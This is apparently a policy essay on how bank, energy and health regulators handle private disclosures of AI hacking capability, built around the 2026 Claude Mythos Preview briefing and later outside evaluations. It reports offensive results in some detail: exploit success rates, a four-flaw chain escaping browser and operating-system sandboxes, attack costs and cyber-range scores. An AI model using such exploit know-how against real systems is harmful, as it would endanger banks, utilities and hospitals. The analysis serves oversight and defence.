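# How sector regulators should respond to privately disclosed AI capability jumps

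## What an AI developer discloses and what a sector regulator can do

When companies test advanced AI models before release, they sometimes discover an ability that could do serious harm, such as finding weak points in the software that banks, power grids and hospitals run on and using them to break in. A company may then make a capability disclosure, which means telling a government authority privately before, or instead of, telling the public. Sector regulators, the agencies that each supervise a single industry, often have the most at stake. They have wide powers over banks, utilities or medical device makers but usually none over the AI company. How they should respond became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned officials about its Mythos models.

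An AI company might tell the head of technology risk at a banking regulator that its newest, unreleased model can find flaws in the operating systems and browsers that nearly every bank uses, and can write working attacks on them. If the company does not offer the model for inspection and the regulator has no team that could test it, the official must decide whether to tell the banks, and how much to demand of them, on the word of a firm that gains customers from a reputation for powerful models. The official can send examiners to ask any supervised bank how fast it installs security updates, but has no right to send them to the AI company.

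### Claims, flaws and incidents

How a regulator should respond depends largely on what the caller reported, because the same phone call can convey three quite different messages.

A capability claim describes what a model can do, such as break into corporate networks without human help. It does not identify a vulnerable product or a specific flaw, so nobody can use it to make a particular repair. Firms can only take general precautions, such as installing updates faster, separating parts of their networks so that one break-in does not spread, and rehearsing recovery from backups. The regulator can ask who already has the model, when others will get it, and whether anyone besides the developer has tested it.

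A vulnerability report is about a product. It describes a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker could use, and a good one names the product, the version and the way to trigger the flaw. The maker can usually reproduce the flaw, which settles fairly quickly whether the report is true. The maker also has to write the fix, so the report should go to the maker first and stay secret until the fix is out. A regulator who receives one by accident should pass it to the maker and not circulate it. Even keeping a copy carries a risk, because regulators' own files can be breached. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) and the other US bank regulators promised to notify banks within 72 hours of discovering a material breach of confidential supervisory information.

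An incident report describes an event, such as a break-in to a computer system or a service outage. Regulators know this kind of disclosure best. US banks must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred, according to the *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks. After an incident, there are logs to read and damage to contain, and other firms may need a warning the same day.

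A developer may well disclose a few vulnerabilities as evidence for a capability claim, which is useful because outsiders can check them. But ten real flaws prove only that the model, with whatever human help it had, found ten flaws. They don't show how much the search cost, how often it failed, or whether the model would do as well against the control software in a power station.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a US early-warning system modeled on how security researchers report software flaws. "Finders" would report dangerous capabilities to a government coordinator, who would pass the noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies able to act on them, to give them as much time as possible before the news became public. I think this model works for routing reports but is misleading about the remedy. A software maker can remove a flaw, but an AI developer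 can only restrict its own model, and other developers will probably reach the same capability. Disclosing a capability therefore gives agencies time to prepare for it.

### Why the days between finding and fixing matter

How much the time is worth depends on how soon attackers have an exploit and how soon firms install a patch. A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability, and an exploit is a working method of using one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A firm is in danger from the day an attacker has an exploit until the day the firm installs the patch. The maker decides when the patch comes out, and the firm decides how soon to install it. A more capable model brings forward the day the attacker has an exploit.

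Defenders have long relied on having time to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, explains where that time came from in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). By custom, whoever finds a serious flaw tells the software's maker first and often waits as long as 90 days before publishing it. Attackers then needed time and skill to turn the published flaw into a working attack. Patches help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw, which they can then exploit against anyone who has not yet updated. The ESRB reports that current models can make that comparison and write the exploit in well under a day, which cuts the defenders' margin from weeks to hours.

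Some of that slack had gone before 2026. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the average time to exploit a vulnerability fell to minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks typically start a week before the patch exists. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Suppose a bank installs every patch 30 days after release. On the 2018 average, it patched about a month before attacks began. On the 2025 average, attackers have a working exploit for 37 days before the bank patches, and for the first seven there is no patch to install. A regulator that only tells banks to patch faster can therefore help with at most 30 of those days. These averages cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers went on to exploit, so the typical flaw is less urgent.

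A capability disclosure can improve defenders' odds if they use the model, or the warning, to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. They may not have long. *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers*, a policy proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that models such as Mythos are on average only months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

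### What the regulators can do

The OCC is a fair example of a sector regulator in finance, and it has strong powers. It supervises about a thousand institutions, which hold roughly two thirds of all US bank assets, and employs some 2,000 examiners. It fully examines each bank every 12 to 18 months, including its technology and cybersecurity, and the law lets it return as often as it likes. It also issues guidance, forwards alerts from other agencies and meets bank executives. When examiners find a problem, they can send the board a written notice called a "matter requiring attention", and the agency can escalate to cease-and-desist orders and fines.

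An enforcement action has to be based on a violation of law or an unsafe practice at the bank, so a new AI model somewhere else isn't grounds for one. A secret warning about the model can only change what counts as safe. For example, a patching schedule that was tolerable last year may not be tolerable now. The OCC's formal enforcement actions are also public, so an agency that wants to keep a disclosure quiet has to work through examinations and private letters.

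The OCC can also examine some outside companies, but only for the services they provide to banks. If an AI developer sold its model to banks, that authority might cover the service the banks were buying, but it probably would not cover an unreleased model in the developer's laboratory.

In the electricity sector, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can direct the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, to write a binding security standard. When FERC did so for supply-chain risks, some parties objected that it lacked the authority. According to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's publication, FERC rejected the objection but stressed that the standard would directly bind only companies registered with NERC, not their suppliers. *NERC Proposes to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks in CIP Supply Chains*, by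 the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that suppliers would still be affected because utilities would write the new requirements into their purchasing. That indirect pressure works on a software vendor that wants a utility's business, but not on an AI company whose model endangers utilities that have never bought anything from it.

Binding standards are also slow. IFP says they are years away on NERC's current course for data centers, while AI cyber capabilities double about every five months. NERC can act faster by issuing an alert. In 2026 it sent one about the strain that data centers put on the grid, which required registered companies to acknowledge it by May 11 and report what they were doing by August 3 (Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations*, 2026). Those twelve weeks between deadlines are fast for a regulator but long compared with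 an exploit that takes a day. NERC also houses the industry's threat-sharing center, the E-ISAC, which it keeps separate from its enforcement staff so that companies will speak freely, as Ball (2025) told a congressional committee.

In health, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises makers of medical devices. It reviews riskier devices before sale, inspects factories, publishes safety warnings, and can order a recall when a device would probably cause serious harm. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have had to show the agency a plan for handling vulnerabilities. These powers cover the company that builds an infusion pump, but not the hospital's network, scheduling system or billing software, any of which an attacker might find easier to get into than the pump.

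Regulators in all three sectors can also call meetings, which requires hardly any legal authority. In April 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called a meeting with the heads of several large banks to discuss Claude Mythos Preview. The legal writer Ovais Rehman Shah points out in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* that if a bank receives a warning at an informal meeting and later suffers a breach, shareholders or authorities may ask why it did not act. Without a written summary, neither side can show what the warning was. Shah expects energy, health care and transport to face the same problem.

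None of these agencies can inspect the developer's model, test it, or delay its release. Financial authorities have acknowledged this indirectly. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, called on governments to support safe model release as a priority, while the FSB (2026) was looking at steps "within its mandate and expertise". New York is a partial exception. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a state law that requires large developers to file statements with an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. A filing requirement gives a regulator much less power than a right to test, and reporting laws elsewhere mostly send the information to other agencies.

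### Why the developer knows more

An AI developer knows more about its model than a regulator does partly because it trained the model, ran the tests and saw the failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what developers know and outsiders often do not: the training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal evaluations.

A developer's information advantage over a regulator is nearly total when a model is unreleased. Once a model is on sale, the regulator learns something from user complaints, outside research and competitors' analysis, even if the developer stays silent. None of these sources exist for a model that runs only inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* also identifies a circular legal problem. A regulator needs facts such as a model's training compute or capabilities to show that a law covers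 it, but often cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

Published test scores are of limited help to supervisors. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, that models are outgrowing the standard benchmarks. When the best models all score near 100 percent, a supervisor can no longer judge from the scores how far the models' abilities extend beyond the test. Supervisors who rely on benchmarks or on the developer's own certification may therefore underestimate a model, even though developers are usually suspected of exaggerating.

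Developers' promises don't give a regulator much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest was 34 percent. The policies qualified many of the important decisions with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leaves outsiders little to check a company's conduct against. The scores measure only the written policies, and practice may be better or worse. In 2023 leading developers promised the White House that they would share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and others, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had set up a way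 to monitor whether they kept their promises.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts useful information about an internal model into four groups: what it can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards surround it, and who makes the decisions. A regulator who is told privately about a capability jump can at least use this list to ask better questions.

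The developer's advantage has limits, though. New abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed for a while, so even an honest report may be incomplete. The developer also does not know which banks run the vulnerable software, how long they take to patch it, or which payment system would stop if one supplier went down. The regulator knows more of this, but not all of it. The ESRB notes that the EU's register of banks' technology suppliers may miss dependencies further down the chain. Judging the danger takes information from both sides, which seems to me a good reason for the regulator to stay in contact with the developer.

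### Acting on nothing, ignoring something

The regulator can err by acting on a claim that turns out to be unfounded or by ignoring one that turns out to be true.

Acting on an unfounded claim can disrupt banks and weaken their security. Banks test updates before installing them because a bad update can stop a payment system, and regulators themselves require much of that testing. If a regulator tells every bank to patch at once, some will break their own systems. The ESRB cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which by some estimates cost the Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion, with no attacker involved. Staff looking for a flaw that doesn't exist also have less time to fix real ones, and repeated false alarms will make banks slower to respond to later warnings.

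Ignoring a true claim can do far more harm than acting on a false one, because so many firms run the same software. Adrian and colleagues argue that AI endangers finance mainly through scale, more than through new kinds of attack, because attackers can quickly find the same weakness and use it against many institutions at the same time. A regulator who waits for proof may not act until several banks have already been attacked.

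Most disclosure is still voluntary, so a regulator that leaks a disclosure, or punishes the company for making it, will be told less in future. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes how vague definitions also lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, which overwhelms whoever reads the reports, and others to report nothing, for fear that a given report falls outside the legal protections.

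The harm from acting on a false claim or ignoring a true one depends on the response. Asking banks to check that their backups work wastes little effort if the claim is false and prevents a good deal of damage if it is true. Ordering them to install every update within a day carries different risks and needs much better evidence. Regulators can roughly estimate how much better.

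## The April 2026 briefing of US bank chiefs on Claude Mythos Preview

US financial authorities had to make that kind of estimate quickly in April 2026. Anthropic had told officials that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit flaws in the operating systems and browsers that banks use. On April 7, the day the company announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to a private meeting about it. Neither official published an account of what he told the banks.

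### Who knew before April 7

Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic briefed senior officials and important people in the industry, according to a source in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Beforehand, it also consulted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies and public bodies defend their networks, according to Ovais Rehman Shah in Notice & Comment. About a week before the launch, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies. The two officials asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report relayed in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

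Some of the news had already leaked. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft post about Mythos in which Anthropic predicted a wave of models that would outpace defenders.

*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent took a more active part in AI policy after financial institutions also warned him that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's own payment systems. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of its traffic if it went down. By April, Bessent had heard from the banks, which knew which failures would do the most damage, and from Anthropic, which knew what the model could do.

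### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic set up a restricted program for Mythos Preview instead of putting it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the program as an attempt to use the model for defense before others build something similar. Eleven outside partners joined at the start: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own code and open-source code.

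Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free usage ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The company promised to publish a report on the lessons within 90 days, by early July. In October it merged the program into a larger one with three levels of access.

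JPMorgan was the only bank in the first group given access. S&P Global (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon said on earnings calls that they had since gained access. This put regulators in an awkward position, because the company that reported the danger also sold the best tool against it and alone decided which banks could have it.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents the technical case. It reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in about a month, including some in every major operating system and browser. The team also gave Mythos Preview and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed, and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos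 Preview succeeded 181 times. The test version of Firefox lacked the "sandbox" that confines a break-in to one part of the program, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a real user's computer. But the team also describes a separate exploit in which the model chained four flaws together to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program takes in data. The testers graded each crash from one to five, where five means the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level three once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs.

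Carlini and colleagues also report costs, which a regulator needs to estimate who could afford such attacks. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine over the network, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. In another case, the model turned a publicly known Linux flaw into an exploit that gave complete control of the machine, in less than a day and for under $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had a working one by morning.

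Outsiders could check only a little of this at the time. Software makers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish the rest. It instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. A hash lets Anthropic show later that it had a file in April, but not that the file contains a real exploit. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the files could be empty.

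The "thousands" figure also rests on the model's own severity ratings. Human reviewers checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model on 89 percent of them, and to within one level on 98 percent. That agreement is high, but Anthropic paid the reviewers and sent them the most severe bugs first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest. The post also reports limits. The model could not build a working exploit for a serious flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers apart, and Anthropic doubted that anyone could easily exploit a 16-year-old bug the model found in a popular video library.

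Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) points out that none of the examples involved a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser flaw that let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The public evidence on April 7 therefore supported worry about software that banks and everyone else use, but it gave no information about any particular bank. Independent tests of the model came later.

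### The meeting at the Treasury

Bessent and Powell held the meeting at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. Five chief executives attended: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, which already had access to the model, could not attend. Many of the executives were in town for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, the big banks' lobby group. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the aim was to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

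Powell's presence mattered to some of those people because having the Fed chair in the room made the warning look more like a judgment about the banking system and less like a move in the government's separate dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was contesting the label in court.

Bloomberg made the meeting public two days later, on Thursday. The Fed declined to comment and the Treasury did not respond. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed on television that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers. He also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic gave a different reason in its own announcement, saying it had not yet built safeguards able to block the model's most dangerous outputs.

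Bessent played the meeting down. "It wasn't really to sound the alarm, it got overdramatized," he said in an April 13 interview, adding that the executives happened to be in town (Semafor, *Bessent*, 2026). Three weeks later, when a television interviewer asked him whether Americans should worry about AI being used to hack their bank accounts, he answered "You should" (Miami Herald, *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account*).

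Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, seems to have been the first official to describe the meeting in a prepared text. In her April 27 speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) called discussions of this type "extremely beneficial" but did not report what anyone had said. She also said that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to Mythos. Most banks had heard about the danger from newspapers. Of the OCC's 961 banks, 695 have less than $1 billion in assets.

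### What an unrecorded warning does to a bank's legal position

Shah identifies three bodies of law under which the April 7 meeting could count against a bank that later suffers a breach, though the force of each depends on the details.

The most direct is the duty of directors to watch for serious risks. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such risks to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened the duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. It let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who ignore a "red flag" about a central risk can be personally liable. Shah notes that no court has decided whether a personal warning from the Treasury secretary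 and the Fed chair is such a red flag.

Plaintiffs rarely win these cases, though, because they have to show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Delaware judges dismissed one such suit in 2021, over the data breach at Marriott, and another in 2022, over the one at SolarWinds. In the SolarWinds case, the judge found that weak oversight of cybersecurity did not amount to bad faith. A board would have more trouble explaining why it ignored a warning its chief executive had heard from Powell, provided the shareholders could prove what Powell said.

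The second body of law is the cybersecurity disclosure rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023. It requires public companies to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but a warning isn't an incident, so this requirement does not apply. The rule also requires companies to describe each year how they manage material cyber risks and how the board oversees them. Shah argues that a private briefing by two senior officials is a credible source of material information, and that lawyers with no written account of it cannot tell whether the company's existing disclosures are still adequate. Federal rules also forbid banks to publish confidential supervisory information without permission, and it is unclear whether a Fed chair's remarks at a Treasury meeting count as such.

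Shah's third route is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair business practices. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court agreed that careless data security can be an unfair practice. The court weighed the probability and size of the harm to customers against the cost of better security. After an official warning, a company should assume a higher probability of harm, which makes the same security look less reasonable. The FTC could not bring this case against the five banks, however, because the FTC Act excludes banks from its authority. The banking agencies enforce the same prohibition against them. The FTC would be a more realistic threat to a payment company or software supplier that received a similar warning.

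Shah does not discuss a fourth risk, insider trading. US securities law prohibits trading on important nonpublic information in breach of a duty of trust. Anthropic published its claims about the model on the day of the meeting, but the public did not learn until Thursday that the Treasury and the Fed were worried enough to call in the banks. The officials and companies that Anthropic briefed before the launch knew about the model even earlier, when the news could plausibly have moved the shares of software and security firms.

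An executive who trades in his own bank's shares already owes a duty to its shareholders. For trades in other companies, liability usually depends on whether he had agreed to keep the information confidential, which would be hard to establish without any record of the meeting. A regulator planning a private warning can easily address this by stating at the start that the contents are confidential and keeping a list of attendees.

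### Shah's proposal for a written procedure

Shah wants the Treasury, the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to work with CISA on joint guidance for meetings like this one. He prefers a supervisory letter to a formal rule because agencies can issue one without the long public consultation that a rule requires. The guidance would have four parts.

- **When to convene.** The agencies should have a credible technical assessment that a model is materially better than earlier tools at finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, evidence that it has done so against software in use at supervised firms, and a finding that the normal supervisory channels are inadequate. They could still call a meeting in other circumstances.
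- **Who attends.** The chief executive should come in person. Invitations should go at least to the systemically important banks, to other financial firms that a council of US regulators has designated as systemically important, and to major energy and health care organizations chosen for their exposure.
- **A written summary.** The agencies should send one to those who attended, within a fixed period. It would stay confidential.
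- **What follows.** Each organization should pass the summary to the board committee in charge of risk, document its response and include the findings in its regular cybersecurity assessments.

Shah considers the objection that officials have good reasons to leave such talks unwritten. Litigants can obtain written records through the courts, and a record sets a sort of precedent that limits what the agency can do next time. He replies that the agencies already lost much of this freedom by holding the meeting. The chief executives know that they received a significant warning, and their lawyers are now working out what it required without help from the officials who gave it.

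Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a law firm memo from the following week, supports his view. It had to rely on press reports to describe the meeting. It advised companies to patch faster, check their software suppliers, restrict access to their systems and improve detection, and it acknowledged that none of this was new. Bessent's remarks on April 13 make the same point, but they would help a bank defend itself against a shareholder who quoted Hassett in a lawsuit.

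The reply only partly answers the objection. Shah relies on the bank examination privilege, which protects communications between banks and their supervisors, but a court can override that privilege for good cause. The privilege also doesn't cover power companies or hospitals, which he wants to attend as well, so their copies of the summary would need some other protection.

His first condition raises a harder problem because most of the technical assessment in early April came from Anthropic, and a summary that repeated it on government letterhead could make an unverified claim look like an official finding. The agencies could avoid this by recording who made each claim and whether anyone else had tested it. This record would also help a bank decide how much to spend on responding to the warning. The procedure would reach only the largest firms, although smaller banks run the same operating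 systems and have fewer people to defend them.

### Senator Warren's objection

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thought the meeting was a poor substitute for supervision. In a June 3 letter to Bessent (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she wrote that he and the agencies had "merely convened a meeting with big bank CEOs" and asked Anthropic for access to the model, while continuing to weaken the supervisors who would have to follow up.

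Her main example is a rule proposed by the OCC and the FDIC in October 2025 that would narrow the definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Warren says the proposal would let examiners act on a cybersecurity weakness only if an incident was "likely", not merely "possible" or "plausible", to materially harm the bank's financial condition. She argues that cyber risk seldom meets this test, especially for a known flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

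Suppose, for illustration, that slow patching gives a bank a 5 percent chance of a ruinous attack this year. Such an attack is plausible but not likely, so the examiner cannot call the practice unsafe. Even if a private warning about a new model raised the estimate to 15 percent, the examiner still could not. Yet if all 961 of the OCC's banks patched that slowly, a 5 percent risk would mean about 48 ruinous attacks a year on average. Because the banks share so much software, the attacks would tend to come together, with few in most years and a great many in a bad one. Financial authorities worry most that these models could enable attacks on many banks at once, and a test applied to one bank at a time does not account for that risk.

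Warren also objected to staff cuts. The Fed was reducing the number of its bank supervisors, and CISA, which scans banks' internet-facing systems for weaknesses on request, had lost almost a third of its workforce. She asked Bessent eight questions, including whether the Treasury had studied how the proposed rule would affect cyber risk, and requested answers by June 16.

The Treasury does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. The closest it came to a reply was Bessent's remarks in early June, around the time of a White House order on AI and cybersecurity that also gave the Treasury a clearinghouse for software flaws. FedScoop reports that he had brought the AI companies together with the largest banks, and that he said the banks were working on standards that other industries could learn from, since banks have the strongest cybersecurity departments. The six largest banks may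 well have strong departments, but that doesn't address Warren's point about what examiners can do with a bank that falls behind.

Bowman had offered a better defense of the new approach in April, when she said the Fed was concentrating on the problems that cause banks to fail and that supervisors had stretched some earlier guidance well beyond its purpose. Examiners who spend less time on paperwork have more time for serious weaknesses. But the argument works only if the agencies count a shared software flaw as a serious weakness before it has cost any bank money.

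### What US regulators did next

The regulators' most concrete step was to give the largest banks more time to work on their defenses. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 20 the Fed and the OCC were postponing some of these banks' cyber examinations. Its anonymous sources insisted that examiners were still in touch with the banks and that a delay did not mean less oversight. Dimon said he thought JPMorgan had hundreds of people working on the problem full time. Examinations take up the time of many of the same specialists, so the pause was a sensible response to a claim that nobody had fully verified. It had little downside, and the agencies could reverse it at any time.

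It also suits the big banks better than the rest. The banks with access to Mythos had a list of flaws to fix, and the OCC was trying out the model too, which gave it some basis for judging their work. A bank without access would have had no such list, and postponing its examination would have removed one of the few occasions when an outsider looked at its patching.

Regulators gave little written advice on the threat. The OCC's spring banking risk report noted that AI could speed up the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and recommended timely patching and multifactor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password (quoted in RegReport, *New AI products on market present possible risks, benefits*, 2026). New York's financial regulator went further on May 21, six weeks after the Treasury meeting, when it issued guidance devoted to frontier AI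 to every firm it supervises. The guidance urged firms to make sure that their security programs could promptly flag the weaknesses such models exploit, according to Jarvis's *NY Cautions Banks About Cyber Risks From Advanced AI* (2026).

Most of what the federal agencies wrote in 2026 was about banks' own use of AI. Ten days after the meeting, they replaced their guidance on model risk, which covers the mathematical models banks use for tasks like credit scoring. The OCC excluded generative AI and AI agents from the new guidance, and the agencies planned to ask for public comment on those separately. The OCC (2026) also drew up a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", which includes a part on cybersecurity. These documents could help a bank whose own AI agent misbehaves, but they offer much less to a bank whose attackers have a better model than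 it does. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that several state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the agencies' decision to leave AI agents out of their guidance.

A bank that has used Mythos to search its systems holds a list of its own unpatched flaws, and examiners may ask to see it. This makes breaches at the regulators a more serious worry for banks. In July the regulators partly addressed that worry by promising to tell banks promptly about breaches of the regulators' own files. But in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, Pape (2026) describes the promise as part of "a memo nobody can enforce", whereas the banks' own reporting deadline is a binding rule. A written summary of a private AI warning would be kept in the same files.

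By the autumn officials were speaking more urgently, but the formal requirements had changed little. Bowman said on September 29 that bank boards and managers should be active in preventing cyber incidents and that oversight should vary with a bank's size and complexity, according to *Bowman* by Campbell (2026). In October *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Warren was still calling for the agencies to scrap the policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize a bank and to escalate the criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

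## How outsiders tested the claims about Mythos Preview

When the Treasury and the Fed called in the bank chiefs, nearly all the evidence about Mythos Preview came from the company selling it. Over the next two months, a British government laboratory, an independent research group, rival security companies and the software's maintainers each checked part of the company's claims. Their results mostly support the claim that the model was far better than earlier ones at writing exploits, but it is much less clear whether it was also far better at finding flaws.

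### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has measured the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, published its results within a week of the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, called "capture-the-flag", the model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which proves that the break-in worked. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

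The other kind is a "cyber range", a simulated network where the model has to chain many steps together. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent.

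The range was also easier to attack than a real company's network. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the range, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business networks by itself, but it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so an energy regulator can learn little from the failure about attacks on control equipment.

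In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, as Kumail Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger version since April 7, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Some early outside tests had measured a weaker version, so an official who relied on them would have underestimated the model that banks and software companies already had. It therefore helps to check which version was tested before interpreting a score.

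In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the faster estimate. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

### Writing exploits and finding flaws

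Epoch AI assessed the two parts of Anthropic's claim separately. For the part about exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. A model this good would have arrived around November 2026 on that trend, instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

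Some critics had pointed out that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on well-known benchmarks. Epoch's explanation is that the tests were too easy, since a benchmark can't show which model is better when both score near the maximum. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), gives results from ExploitBench, a newer and harder test built from 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview reached the top level, running code of its own choosing, on 16 to 18 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. The essay adds that GPT-5.5 is much cheaper to run and is probably the better choice for most security work.

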